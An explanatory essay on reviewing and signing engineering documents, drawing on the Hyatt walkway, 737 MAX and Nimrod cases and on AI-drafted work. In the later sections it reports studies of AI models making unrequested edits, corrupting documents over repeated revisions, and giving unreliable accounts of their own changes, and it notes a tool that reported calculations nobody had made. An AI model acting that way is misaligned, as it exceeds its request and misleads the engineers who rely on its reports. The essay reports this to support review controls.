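When two people hang from one rope, each has to grip hard enough to hold their own weight. If the lower one lets go of the rope and holds the other's ankles, the upper one's hands have to carry both of them, though the load on the rope stays the same. The change was easy to miss because the total load on the roof and the upper rods also stayed the same, so a reviewer who compared only those totals would have found nothing wrong.

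To find out how strong the connection was, the Bureau built copies of the beam ends and loaded them until they failed. It also tested a few pieces from the wreckage, and their strengths were near the top of the range for the copies. The building code did not state a breaking strength for such a connection, so the Bureau multiplied the design loads by 1.67, the lowest safety factor that applied.

| Connection at the end of a fourth-floor beam | One long rod, as approved | Two rods, as built |
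|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20.3 kips | 40.7 kips |
| Breaking strength expected under the code | 33.9 kips | 68 kips |
| Average strength estimated from tests | 20.5 kips | 18.6 kips |
| Strength as a share of what the code implied | 60% | 27% |

The approved design was therefore also too weak. The upper rods fell short of the code, which allowed 21.3 kips on each, while the design load was 40.7 with either arrangement. But the original connection would probably have held that evening. The Bureau estimated from a television crew's videotape that at most 63 people were on the two walkways. With that crowd, no second-floor connection carried more than about 11.5 kips, well under the 20.5 that a single-rod connection could take. The most heavily loaded fourth-floor connection had an estimated strength of 18.2 kips and carried about 21.4, of which 18.9 was the weight of the walkways themselves.

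These estimates could be off by about a kip either way, which is why the walkways could stand for a year with almost no spare capacity. Once any of the six fourth-floor connections failed, the others could not carry its load.

A proper check of the new rods would have revealed both the doubled load and a weakness in the original design. Anyone calculating the connection's strength would have had to ask how a nut could hold up a hollow beam by its thin edges.

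### A second change to the same walkways

The rods were not the only change. To meet the fire rules, the architects and the city agreed on 4 April 1978 to encase the walkways' steel in plasterboard. The structural drawings of the floors date from 30 March. The Bureau could not tell whether anyone revised the structure for the extra weight, which came to 2,310 pounds on a typical span, or about 13% of the total. The same share of the load on the worst connection is

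0.13 × 18.9 ≈ 2.5 kips,

about as much as the people on the walkways added there. Builders also spread extra material on the decks to level them after the concrete had made them sag. Mainly because of heavier decks, the finished spans weighed about 8% more than an estimate from the drawings would give. None of this would have mattered to a connection that met the code.

Accounts conflict on how the engineers came to accept the rods. WJE, an engineering firm, says that the engineers approved the change by telephone and that nobody analysed or tested it. The case study *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* notes that the parties disputed the calls. SGH, an engineering firm hired by the construction manager's insurer, blamed both the flawed connection and the doubled load on a widespread breakdown in communication. The Bureau asked for the design calculations and any change orders for the walkways,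 but the mayor's office could not obtain them.

In 1985 a Missouri judge found Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, guilty of gross negligence. The state revoked their licences the following year.

### The flight-control change on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added software called MCAS to keep the handling consistent with the older models. MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

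The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending the existing 737's certificate. The MAX was the twelfth model derived from the original 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). In this kind of approval, reviewers concentrate on what is new.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, and its safety assessment considered what would happen if the system activated by mistake. During flight tests in 2016, the company extended MCAS to low speeds, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect. According to press reports from 2019, the assessment that the FAA had received limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of tail movement, but the aircraft that airlines flew allowed 2.5 degrees. The reports gave the tail's full nose-down travel as a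 little under 5 degrees, so two uncorrected activations could use it up, compared with about eight under the old limit.

MCAS could act repeatedly, and it relied on a single sensor. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed about six minutes after take-off. A faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS on both flights, and the crashes killed 346 people. The summary of the FAA's later review of the aircraft (FAA, 2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the system's authority over the tail as three separate safety issues.

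The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, examined the approval. Its main finding, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), was that the FAA knew too little about what MCAS did, and was too little involved, to judge whether Boeing's proposed certification work on the system was adequate. The panel also described "undue pressures" on the Boeing staff who did certification work on the FAA's behalf.

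Outdated documents may be only part of the explanation. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the panel found Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators. The final congressional report, which the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote, also blames "a lack of transparency on the part of Boeing's management", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Better control of document versions cannot make a company honest, but it can make an omission harder to excuse if the rules require the company to send every changed limit to whoever approved the old one.

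### Why a dangerous change can look small

At the hotel and at Boeing, the change looked minor in the document where someone made it. A reviewer could see its importance only by comparing it with an assumption recorded in another document, usually by a different team.

| Change | How it looked in its own document | Assumption that no longer held |
|---|---|---|
| Two rods for one at the Hyatt | An extra hole in a beam, four inches from the first | Each beam end carries one walkway |
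| Plasterboard at the Hyatt | A detail to satisfy the fire rules | The weight of the steel and concrete is the weight of the walkway |
| More authority for MCAS | A higher limit in the control software | One wrong activation moves the tail by at most 0.6 degrees |
| Heavier equipment above the beam connection | A new item on a floor plan | The end load on the beam is 300 kN |

Someone reviewing only the changed page is unlikely to catch any of these, because the page is correct when read alone and the person who knows the assumption may never see it. Reviewers also tend to look less closely at a change than at a new document, because they know the rest has already passed.

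The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on safety. Moving a staircase can alter fifty drawings without affecting the structure's safety. In the Hyatt walkways, a change to one detail doubled the load on a connection.

### What an AI system changes without being asked

A person who revises one paragraph of a report normally leaves the rest alone, but a language model often writes out the whole passage or document again and may alter sentences that should have stayed the same. For example, an engineer might ask for a new bolt size in a specification, and the model might also change "at least 35 mm of concrete cover" to "35 mm of concrete cover" in the next paragraph. The new sentence reads well, but a builder could now treat the minimum as a target.

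*DocMEdit* (2025) tested models on updating facts in a document. Of the errors it analyzed, 78.4% were additions that no source supported. Some models changed the writing style without being asked, and others failed to make the update properly and damaged other parts of the text.

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short programs and asked AI models to fix them. Having planted the bugs, they knew the smallest possible repair, which never touched more than two lines. One bug needed a change to a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, with new checks on the input and new ways of handling missing data. The one-line repair and GPT-5.4's repair passed the same tests.

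Across all the models, the repairs that worked included unnecessary changes amounting to about 20% of the program's length. When the researchers told the models to keep as much of the original as possible, this fell to about 13%, and slightly more of the repairs worked. The instruction reduced unnecessary editing for every model and setting they tried. Reviewers also examined 100 of the most heavily edited repairs without knowing which model had made them. Of the repairs they could classify, about four in five contained changes with no good reason, and the rest were reasonable alternative fixes.

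The models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.7 made small edits even without the instruction, while one version of GPT-5.5 strayed over four times as far. Newer models were not always more restrained than the ones they replaced. The programs averaged about ten lines, so the percentages do not transfer to a 200-page safety analysis, but the tendency to make unrequested improvements probably does. In an engineering document, such an improvement is a design change whose consequences nobody has reviewed.

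Repeated editing adds to the damage. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) took real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, crystal structures, recipes and sheet music. They asked a model to make a change, such as splitting a ledger into one file per type of expense, and then to undo it, which should restore the original. After ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, they measured how much of the content had survived. They counted any single round trip that lost at least ten points as a large failure.

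| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | Content intact after 20 edits | Runs with at least one large failure in 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |

These were the three best of 19 models. Many round trips were almost perfect, and a few bad ones caused about 80% of the damage. A firm that has seen an AI tool revise a report correctly five times therefore has little evidence that the sixth revision will be correct.

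Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. A missing table is easier to notice than a table with one altered row.

After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 kept about 91% of the content in documents of roughly 750 words, but only about 60% in documents ten times as long. Removing unrelated files from its input raised its overall score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Giving it tools to edit files directly lowered the score from 71.5% to 68.3%, partly because the models still tended to write out whole files. Laban and colleagues used a basic set of tools, and a better set might give better results.

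Most of these edits reorganised an entire document, which is much harder than amending a paragraph, so the figures overstate the risk for an ordinary revision. The models date from March 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI's had improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months, so current models very likely do better. 17 of the 19 models edited Python programs with almost no damage, which suggests that calculations written as code are safer to revise this way than calculations in prose.

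An AI tool can also produce a different revision when given the same request again, just as one model's scores varied between Yang and Wang's repeated runs. If an engineer discards a revised chapter and has the tool write it again, the reviewer's notes on the first attempt no longer apply, even if the request was identical.

### Keeping the approved version fixed

The first protection is to make the approved text, and the input files and calculations behind it, impossible to edit. The firm stores this version with a number and a code that changes if anyone edits a file, like the codes in the Idaho tool that links sentences to their sources. Everyone, including any AI system, works on a copy.

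Whoever wants a change then writes down what should change and why before anyone edits anything. For the beam connection, they could write "End load rises from 300 to 400 kN because of heavier equipment on the floor above." A phone call can settle a question quickly, but one of the callers has to write down the answer and send it to the other. Otherwise the firm could end up like the parties at the Hyatt, who couldn't agree on what anyone had approved.

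The AI system should return a list of replacements, each with the old passage and the new one, instead of a new document. Conventional software can apply these to the copy and should reject any replacement outside the sections named in the request. This prevents stray edits more reliably than telling the AI system to leave the rest alone, although that instruction is still worth including.

### Comparing every altered line

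Conventional software should also compare the new version with the old one and mark every difference. An AI system's own account of its changes cannot replace this comparison. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge how similar two versions of a document were, and its scores agreed only moderately with those from a method that compared the contents item by item.

The reviewer sorts the marked differences into the requested change, edits that follow from it (such as a new total at the foot of a table), and edits nobody asked for. The reviewer should reject the unrequested edits without debating whether they are improvements. If one of them is a good idea, somebody can request it separately. If unrequested edits are allowed through, a reviewer who receives one requested edit and forty stylistic ones will soon start to skim.

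Reviewers need to compare each revision with the last fully checked version as well as with the previous revision. Each of ten revisions can look harmless next to the one before, yet together they can produce a different design, as the plasterboard and the levelling material together made the walkway heavier. Drawings need the same comparison as text, using software that overlays the two versions.

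Comparing versions cannot reveal a line that should have changed but did not, so the reviewer needs another way to find such lines. Missing needed changes is a weakness of AI revisions, as the redrawn sheets in *CivilCADBench* showed.

### Listing the assumptions a change touches

For each change, the originator should list the quantities it alters and every place that relies on them. For the heavier equipment above the beam connection, which now has five bolts, the list might begin like this.

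| Relies on the end load | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force on each outer bolt, limit 94 kN | 74 kN | 98 kN | Fails |
| Plate and weld | Checked for 300 kN | Not checked for 400 kN | Recalculate |
| Bending in the column, from the 50 mm offset | 15 kNm | 20 kNm | Recalculate the column |
| Load on the foundation | Includes 300 kN from this beam | 100 kN more | Ask the foundation designer |

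People tend to leave out the last row because someone else is responsible for the foundation design. Whoever is responsible for each entry should confirm it, as with the connections to the gas main in the Merrimack Valley. At the Hyatt, a list for the rods would have begun with the nut under the fourth-floor beam and the load it carried before and after the rods were changed, which takes one addition to work out.

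Keeping such a list from the start of a project is much easier than reconstructing it after every change. Each main assumption gets an entry with its value, its source and the documents that use it. AI can help by searching the project's files for every use of a figure, including places where 300 kN appears as 0.3 MN or only as "the load from the frame analysis". A person still has to decide whether each use matters and add any uses that are not in the files.

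### When the full check starts again

The rule for reviewing changes should be strict about a few kinds of change and allow a quick review of the others. Repeating the full check after every change would be safest in theory, but people would save up changes, describe them as corrections or make them informally on site.

| What changed | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Wording or layout, with no effect on a figure, limit or instruction | Reads the altered lines |
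| A figure that only one calculation uses | Recomputes that calculation |
| A load, limit, material or method that other documents rely on | Recomputes everything on the list of affected assumptions |
| The way a load reaches its support, what a safety system can do, or the order of construction or repair | Starts the full check again for the affected system |
| Anything, if nobody can say with confidence what it touches | Starts the full check again |

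The Hyatt rods, the extension of MCAS and the repair plan at the FIU bridge all belong in the fourth row. No independent reviewer saw the FIU plan before a crew began to carry it out. A firm should also repeat the full check after a set number of smaller changes, say ten, even if each was harmless. The number is arbitrary, but setting it in advance avoids arguments about it when a deadline is close.

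The person who led the original check, or someone else with access to its calculations, should decide which row a change belongs in. The person who wants the change should not make that decision. The fabricator had a practical reason to want shorter rods and Boeing had a flight-test problem to solve, so both had reason to see the change as a detail.

AI makes changes after approval harder to review by shortening the time between revisions. Suppose a full check takes five working days, and the client asks for one change a day, which the AI tool drafts within the hour. By the time the reviewer finishes, the document has changed five times, and the approver is tempted to sign the newest version when only the oldest has been checked. Assigning more reviewers doesn't solve this, since each would be checking a different version.

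The firm should hold new changes while a check is under way and release them together afterwards, with one list of affected assumptions for the whole batch. Changes that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so the reviewer has to recompute with all of them in place. If a change cannot wait because the approved version is dangerous, the firm should stop the work that depends on that version. The approver signs only the version whose code matches the code the reviewer recorded.

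## Who signs, and what the signature means

A matching code shows that the approver signed the version the reviewer recorded, but not that either of them examined it. Three organisations helped approve the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, and the one acting as independent adviser approved it without reading any of the manufacturer's reports.

### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing, the crew received warnings of fire and smoke. They turned towards Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. The crew could not reach the part of the fuselage that was burning, and no extinguishing system covered it.

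Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for the defence secretary and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and entered a bay where a hot-air duct ignited it. The duct and the valve that let the fuel out were both working as designed, according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator Britain set up after the review. The danger was in the design, so people studying the aircraft on paper had a chance to find it.

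The Ministry of Defence had a safety case drawn up for the Nimrod aircraft between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the ministry's own Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

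Haddon-Cave reports in his summary, which a training company reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, was in both groups. The project team later rated that risk "Tolerable".

The safety case also contained false statements about the bay. It listed a fire detection and suppression system that did not exist there. It stated that the duct was used only during engine start, although crews used it throughout the flight to run extra air conditioning. It put the chance of a fuel coupling leak at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the aircraft on operations had about one leak a fortnight. Aircrew and maintenance staff could have corrected these errors, but at RAF Kinloss, a Nimrod base, the operators did not know that the safety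 case existed.

### What each party relied on

Almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. On that assumption, the safety case only had to record what people already knew, and an open hazard was just unfinished paperwork. Each organisation also had a reason to think it did not need to look closely.

| Organisation | What it did | What it relied on |
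|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Presented its work as complete at handover meetings in 2004, without disclosing how many hazards were still open | The aircraft's long record |
| The ministry's project team | Accepted the reports without reading them carefully, then rated the remaining hazards itself | The manufacturer's knowledge of the aircraft |
| QinetiQ | Approved the work without reading any of the reports | What BAE Systems told it at the meetings |

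*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a speech to the oil industry, describes the ministry's assumption that it could relax once it had given the Nimrod safety case to the original manufacturer. QinetiQ never established what its role was, and the project team never properly appointed it to audit the safety case. Inside the project team, the officer in charge of the work handed it to a civilian safety manager. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports the Nimrod review's finding that this manager was too inexperienced for the job and should never have held it.

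The signatures therefore gave three layers of approval, but no layer of examination after BAE Systems had finished. A few minutes with the reports would have raised the alarm. If 40% of the entries in a list of hazards are open, the chance that ten entries picked at random are all closed is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or less than one in a hundred. Someone who opened ten entries would almost certainly have found an open one and asked how many more there were.

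Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. The fire hazard from the duct was already on the list, and insulating the duct properly or turning it off in flight would have removed the source of ignition, wherever the fuel came from. His conclusion therefore depends less on hindsight than such conclusions often do, even though the safety case had not identified how the overflowing fuel reached the bay. In the *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems accepted that it had not followed its own procedures properly and apologised.

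Part of the failure was dishonesty, which a better signature form would not prevent. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had deliberately hidden the number of open hazards from its customer. But the concealment worked only because the project team and QinetiQ did not read documents they already had.

### When a second checker adds little

Experiments on shared checking suggest that people can also check less even when no one has misled them. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people, nearly all students, worked in a simulated chemical plant control room. They did arithmetic to order chemicals, changed the coolant in two tanks, and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to open two readings.

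Some participants worked alone. Others heard that a partner at the next desk was checking the same diagnoses, and that the researchers would judge only the pair's combined result. A partition kept them from seeing each other's screens.

There were 144 diagnoses. People working alone fully checked 112 of them on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Counting a diagnosis as checked if either partner had checked it, the pairs managed 125. If the partners had worked as hard as people did alone, and their gaps had been unrelated, a pair would have checked about

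144 × (1 − 0.22²) ≈ 137,

where 0.22 is the share that a person alone left unchecked. The second person therefore added about half of what a client might expect, for the same cost.

The pairs' lead of 13 over a single person could be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real gain of that size. During the 48-minute session, people working alone checked slightly more over time and people with partners slightly less, so the difference between them grew. The automated system never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how often people checked, not how many errors they found.

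Cymek's follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included failures for participants to find. People who shared the check and expected feedback only on the team's result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. People who shared the check but expected feedback on their own performance found about as many failures as people working alone, and the two partners together found more than one person did.

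A drop of a quarter does a lot of damage to a double check. In the earlier example with 100 errors in a set of drawings, two unrelated checks that each found 70% let 9 errors through. If sharing the job cuts each detection rate by a quarter, from 70% to 52.5%, the two checks let through

0.475 × 0.475 ≈ 0.23, or 23 errors.

One person working alone would let through 30, slightly more than two checkers with a shared blind spot let through in the same example. A real pair may well have both problems.

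Adding still more people can make the group less reliable. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who assumed that each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Under that assumption, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. The Florida footbridge had 37 reviewers, but nobody knows how much each added reviewer lowers reliability in engineering reviews.

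A machine partner may have a similar effect. In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 people to look for defects on images of circuit boards. Half received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot was mostly reliable but missed five defects. People working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, and people working alone found 4.2. Both groups looked over almost the whole of each board and took their time, so both inspections would have looked careful to a supervisor.

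The robot experiment is closer to document review than the control-room studies are, because one party works after the other and can see the other's marks. An engineer who opens a calculation that an AI checker has already passed is in the same position as the participants. The absence of a mark seems to have reassured the participants, as in other cases of automation bias.

These were short laboratory tasks, and most of the participants had no professional duty to the result, whereas a licensed engineer risks a career and possibly prosecution. But engineers seldom learn which errors they missed, so those in a design office usually don't expect the individual feedback that helped the pairs in the 2018 study. QinetiQ's staff did not read the reports despite their professional duty.

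Two reviewers given the same question may each leave it to the other. A client can lower that risk, without hiring anyone else, by giving them different questions. When the stakes justify assigning two people to one question, each should record a result before learning the other's, and both should know beforehand that someone will compare the records and tell them what they missed.

### An engineer who used AI twice

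In the United States, a licensed engineer's seal is supposed to guarantee that one person was in responsible charge. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body with a widely used code of ethics, has examined what that means when AI writes the draft. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a case from its ethics board, concerns an anonymous environmental engineer, Engineer A, who used AI for two jobs at the same site.

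A client wanted a report on a chemical contaminant, with an analysis of groundwater measurements, and plans for changes to the groundwater installations. Engineer A was a strong engineer but not a confident writer, and the supervisor who used to review the drafts had just retired. Engineer A turned to an AI tool that was new to the market and that he or she had never used.

| | The report | The design documents |
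|---|---|---|
| Before the draft | Gathered the client's information and refined the prompts | Gathered the client's information |
| After the draft | Compared key facts with journal articles, searched for copied wording, made small edits | Took a quick look and adjusted some elements to suit the site |
| What the client found | Two sections that seemed to have different authors, and otherwise satisfactory work | Misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local rules required |
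| The board's view | Under the engineer's direction and control, but unethical in other respects | Not in responsible charge |

The board had no objection to AI as such. About 35 years earlier it had decided that engineers could seal documents made with computer-aided design software, whether they prepared the documents themselves or directed others who did. In 1998 it considered an engineer who bought a CD-ROM advertised as letting people with no highway experience design a highway, and who then offered design services in that unfamiliar field. The board found this unethical. Engineer A, by contrast, knew the field.

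The board accepted Engineer A's checking of the report, comparing it to how an engineer would check an intern's draft. But it criticised Engineer A for putting the client's private information into an open tool without permission, which it treated as publishing the information, and for not citing the technical sources behind the text.

The board found that Engineer A had failed to keep responsible charge of the design documents. It quoted NSPE's definition, which requires an engineer to be actively engaged from conception to completion. The definition expressly excludes someone who reviews documents after they are prepared without having been involved in the design.

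The board did not apply its definition quite as written. Before the drafts appeared, Engineer A did almost the same work in both jobs, collecting information and giving it to the software. The jobs differed mainly in how carefully Engineer A checked the result. So the board accepted a thorough check after the fact for the report, although its definition seems to rule that out. One possible reason is that Engineer A had studied the site's groundwater for over a year and so knew the report's subject independently of the draft, though the design was for the same site. Another possible reason is that a report mostly describes facts, which can be checked afterwards, whereas a design consists of decisions that somebody has to make.

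The board was also unclear about whether Engineer A should have told the client about the AI. In its discussion, it found that the AI had shaped both documents so much that disclosure was warranted. In its conclusions, it found no duty to disclose unless the contract requires it. Kassabian and Lim (2024), a structural engineer and a lawyer who advise design firms on AI, also see no general need for disclosure, except for images, audio and video. They point out that software has helped engineers for decades and that it is hard to state exactly where AI was used. These are fair arguments against a general ethical duty, but a reviewer still needs to know about the AI use, so the client should require disclosure in the contract.

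### What North Carolina requires

State boards, not NSPE, issue and revoke engineering licences. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025), in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, allows AI to help with a task or even produce a final product. In either case, the engineer must keep responsible charge of the whole job, oversee all the input data, and be able to reproduce the output without AI.

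The last requirement is more concrete than NSPE's definition and easier to test. An engineer who cannot work out the force on the outer bolts without the AI tool should not seal the beam connection. Conventional analysis software is presumably acceptable, since the guidelines exclude only AI programs. The rule can sensibly apply only to the figures, choices and conclusions, not the wording, because nobody could reproduce a page of prose exactly.

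However, the rule concerns what the engineer is able to do. Someone who knows how to calculate the twist on the bolts, but doesn't because the draft looks complete, meets this requirement and still misses the error. The rule keeps out signers who could not have found the mistake, but the board relies on other parts of the guidelines to catch those who did not try. Under those parts, engineers should use only data they have verified, examine the work in progress as well as the final product, and be able to answer questions about the decisions in it. They should also keep records of the inputs, the outputs and how they validated them.

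One of the Idaho laboratory's tools drafted a whole safety report in 90 minutes. Work in progress is hard to examine at that speed, so the firm has to create review stages itself. The engineer could approve the loads, the method and the list of required checks before the tool writes anything, then approve the main results before it writes the explanation. Each approval leaves a dated record, which is the kind of evidence the North Carolina board asks for.

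In England, the rules make a bridge's checker responsible for every program used in the check, which has a similar effect without a seal. Neither NSPE nor the North Carolina board cites a court or disciplinary decision about sealed work that AI had drafted. NSPE's board also left legal questions aside. An engineer who wants to know what a licensing board would allow has to judge from the wording of these rules.

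Kassabian and Lim expect software companies' terms of use to disclaim all responsibility for what their products write. The engineer who stamps the drawings and the engineer's firm remain responsible for errors in them.

### Is reading the draft enough?

Critics of sealing AI-drafted work can cite NSPE's definition of responsible charge to argue that someone who only reads a finished document, however long they spend on it, has not directed its preparation and so cannot be in responsible charge. The important decisions, such as which effects to calculate, were made before the signer saw the document.

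The usual reply is that engineers have always sealed work they did not do. A principal engineer in a large firm may seal hundreds of sheets a year that junior staff calculated and drew, and the law accepts this. By this argument, if an engineer may seal a graduate's connection design after checking it, the same check should be enough for an AI's design, which may well contain fewer mistakes.

The reply is right that responsible charge does not depend on who does the calculation, but the rules never allowed an engineer to seal a junior's work after only reading it at the end. The principal is supposed to choose the approach, set the limits, answer questions along the way and reject what is wrong. A principal who first sees a graduate's design on the day of signing also fails NSPE's definition of responsible charge, as would the managers who approved the Merrimack Valley gas plan.

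Both sides could accept that the signer must have directed the work, but an AI system is harder to direct well than a graduate.

A graduate who can't find the bolt offset, or doubts that the load is right, will often ask the principal, who learns from the question where to look. Some AI tools ask questions too, but many fill in what's missing and continue. Kassabian and Lim recommend checking AI output much as one would check a colleague's, and add that the reviewer loses the spoken and unspoken cues that people give when they answer.

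The principal can also ask the graduate how they got a result. The graduate's explanation may be wrong or defensive, but it comes from someone who did the work and remembers some of it. An AI system's explanation may be unrelated to how it got the result, so the signer should treat it as another draft and ask for the input file or the source page.

A principal who has worked with a particular graduate knows which parts of that graduate's work need attention. A firm can learn the same about an AI tool, but the knowledge goes out of date sooner, because the developer may replace the model at any time, and the new one may guess far more or less often.

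Finally, the graduate learns, and after three or four corrected connections will look for twist without being told. A correction to an AI draft usually improves only that draft, unless someone changes the instructions or the template. It also doesn't train a successor to the principal, which is why Kassabian and Lim ask how future engineers will learn to judge work they have never done themselves.

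AI has some advantages over a graduate. A principal can ask it for the same calculation five ways, get a full table of inputs at midnight, and give it more detailed instructions than most graduates would tolerate. An engineer who sets the loads, names the effects to include, and calculates the main results before opening the draft has personally made the important decisions, even though the software wrote every word. On a fair reading of the rules, that engineer is probably in responsible charge and has a better claim to the seal than a principal who skims a graduate's drawings.

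An engineer who receives a finished AI document from another firm, and had no part in preparing it, can review it independently and sign a record of that review. The seal belongs to whoever directed the design. If nobody directed it, an engineer can't make up for that by reading the document carefully and signing it, and someone has to go back and make the decisions again.

### One owner for each question

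After the Nimrod accident, a two-year inquiry had to work out who had been responsible for what. It criticised ten people by name: five from the Ministry of Defence, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ. A firm can assign responsibility in an afternoon, before the work starts, by listing the questions the document has to answer and putting one name beside each.

For the bay where the fire started, the list might have looked like this.

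| Question | Owner | What the owner examines |
|---|---|---|
| Can fuel get into this bay? | An engineer from the maintenance crew | Records of past leaks, and the aircraft itself after refuelling |
| When is the duct hot? | A member of a Nimrod flight crew | What crews do with the duct at each stage of a flight |
| What would put out a fire here? | Someone who has opened the bay | The bay on an aircraft in service |
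| Is any hazard still open? | The leader of the ministry's project team | The full list of hazards, and the evidence behind a sample of the closed ones |

Answering each of these questions requires someone who can go and look, but not an expert in safety cases. The owner has to be that person or someone who will send one. A department or a company cannot be an owner, because everyone in it can assume a colleague is dealing with the question.

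When the questions are divided up, a danger can be missed because it falls under none of them. One more person should own the whole list, with the authority to add questions, reopen an answer and hold up the approval. The same arrangement helped the teams of AI agents that wrote software for treating sepsis. An AI system can suggest questions and collect evidence for an owner, but it can't be an owner, because nobody can hold it accountable afterwards.

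A question with a single owner can still have a second checker. The owner is responsible for the question and decides with the client whether someone else should work on it separately.

### A signature that states what was examined

Most signature blocks offer one word, such as "checked" or "approved", and the next person in line has to guess what it covers. Louis Berger's certificate for the Florida footbridge had the same defect at greater length. The signer should instead write two or three sentences about what he or she examined, what it was compared with, and what was left out. The checker of the beam connection, which now has five bolts, might write:

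"I took the 300 kN end load from the frame analysis, revision C, and calculated 74 kN on each outer bolt before I opened the draft. The draft has the same figure. I did not check the weld, the column or the frame analysis."

The approver's statement would be different, because the approver did a different job:

"I read the check record and compared it with the list of questions. The weld has not been checked yet. I did not repeat any calculation. The fabricator may not start until the weld has been checked and I have signed again."

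Anyone reading these can see that someone checked the bolts with an independent calculation and nobody checked the weld. From the word "checked" on the drawing, the approver could easily have believed that the whole connection was safe. QinetiQ's signer would have had to write "I have not read the reports", and few people would sign that.

The signer has to write the statement personally, because an AI tool could fill in a convincing one in seconds. AiVA, for example, reported load calculations for the Farley power station that nobody had made. The 74 kN figure makes the statement harder to fake, because the checker's dated note should contain the same number. A supervisor can ask, without warning, to see one in every ten or twenty of these notes.

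Conventional software should add a line, which the signer cannot edit, stating how many questions are still open. On the Nimrod project, that line would have shown every signer that 40% of the hazards were open. The approver should have to give a written reason for signing while any question is open, and should not be able to close a question by changing its label. The Nimrod project team rated hazard H73 "Tolerable" without evidence that it was.

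Detailed statements could tempt people to check less, since a signer who says they checked only the bolts can't be blamed for the weld. Lawyers and insurers may well encourage this. To guard against it, the owner of the list has to compare the statements with the questions and send back any question that nobody has covered. If every signer has excluded the weld, the firm then finds the gap on paper, while it is still cheap to fix.

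The firm should also remove the signature lines of people whose honest statement would be "I examined nothing and relied on the others", because their names give later readers confidence they should not have. These people can receive a copy of the document instead. With fewer signers, each one also has fewer colleagues to rely on.

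## Deciding how much checking a draft needs

A firm that wants its engineers to properly examine every document they sign may soon run short of engineers, because AI tools write much faster than people can check. The US Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that an AI tool had written a 208-page section of a reactor licence application in one day, work that usually takes a team of people four to six weeks.

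### A licence chapter in a day

Everstar's tool, Gordian, converted a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into chapter 5 of a commercial licence application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Specialists had already written the analysis in the form that the department requires for test reactors, and Gordian did not analyse the reactor's safety itself. Specialists also wrote the tool's instructions for each step, which told it to cite its sources and check its own work, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026).

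An expert who reviewed the chapter called it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first issue that people will later correct. Gordian pointed out gaps and inconsistencies in its sources, but it had trouble telling a safety limit, which a plant must never exceed, from an operating range, within which operators normally keep it. A reviewer who traced a mislabeled figure to its source would find the same number there and might not notice that the label was wrong.

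Neither the department nor Nuclear News reports how long the expert's review took or how many errors it found, so it is unclear how much of the four to six weeks the tool saved.

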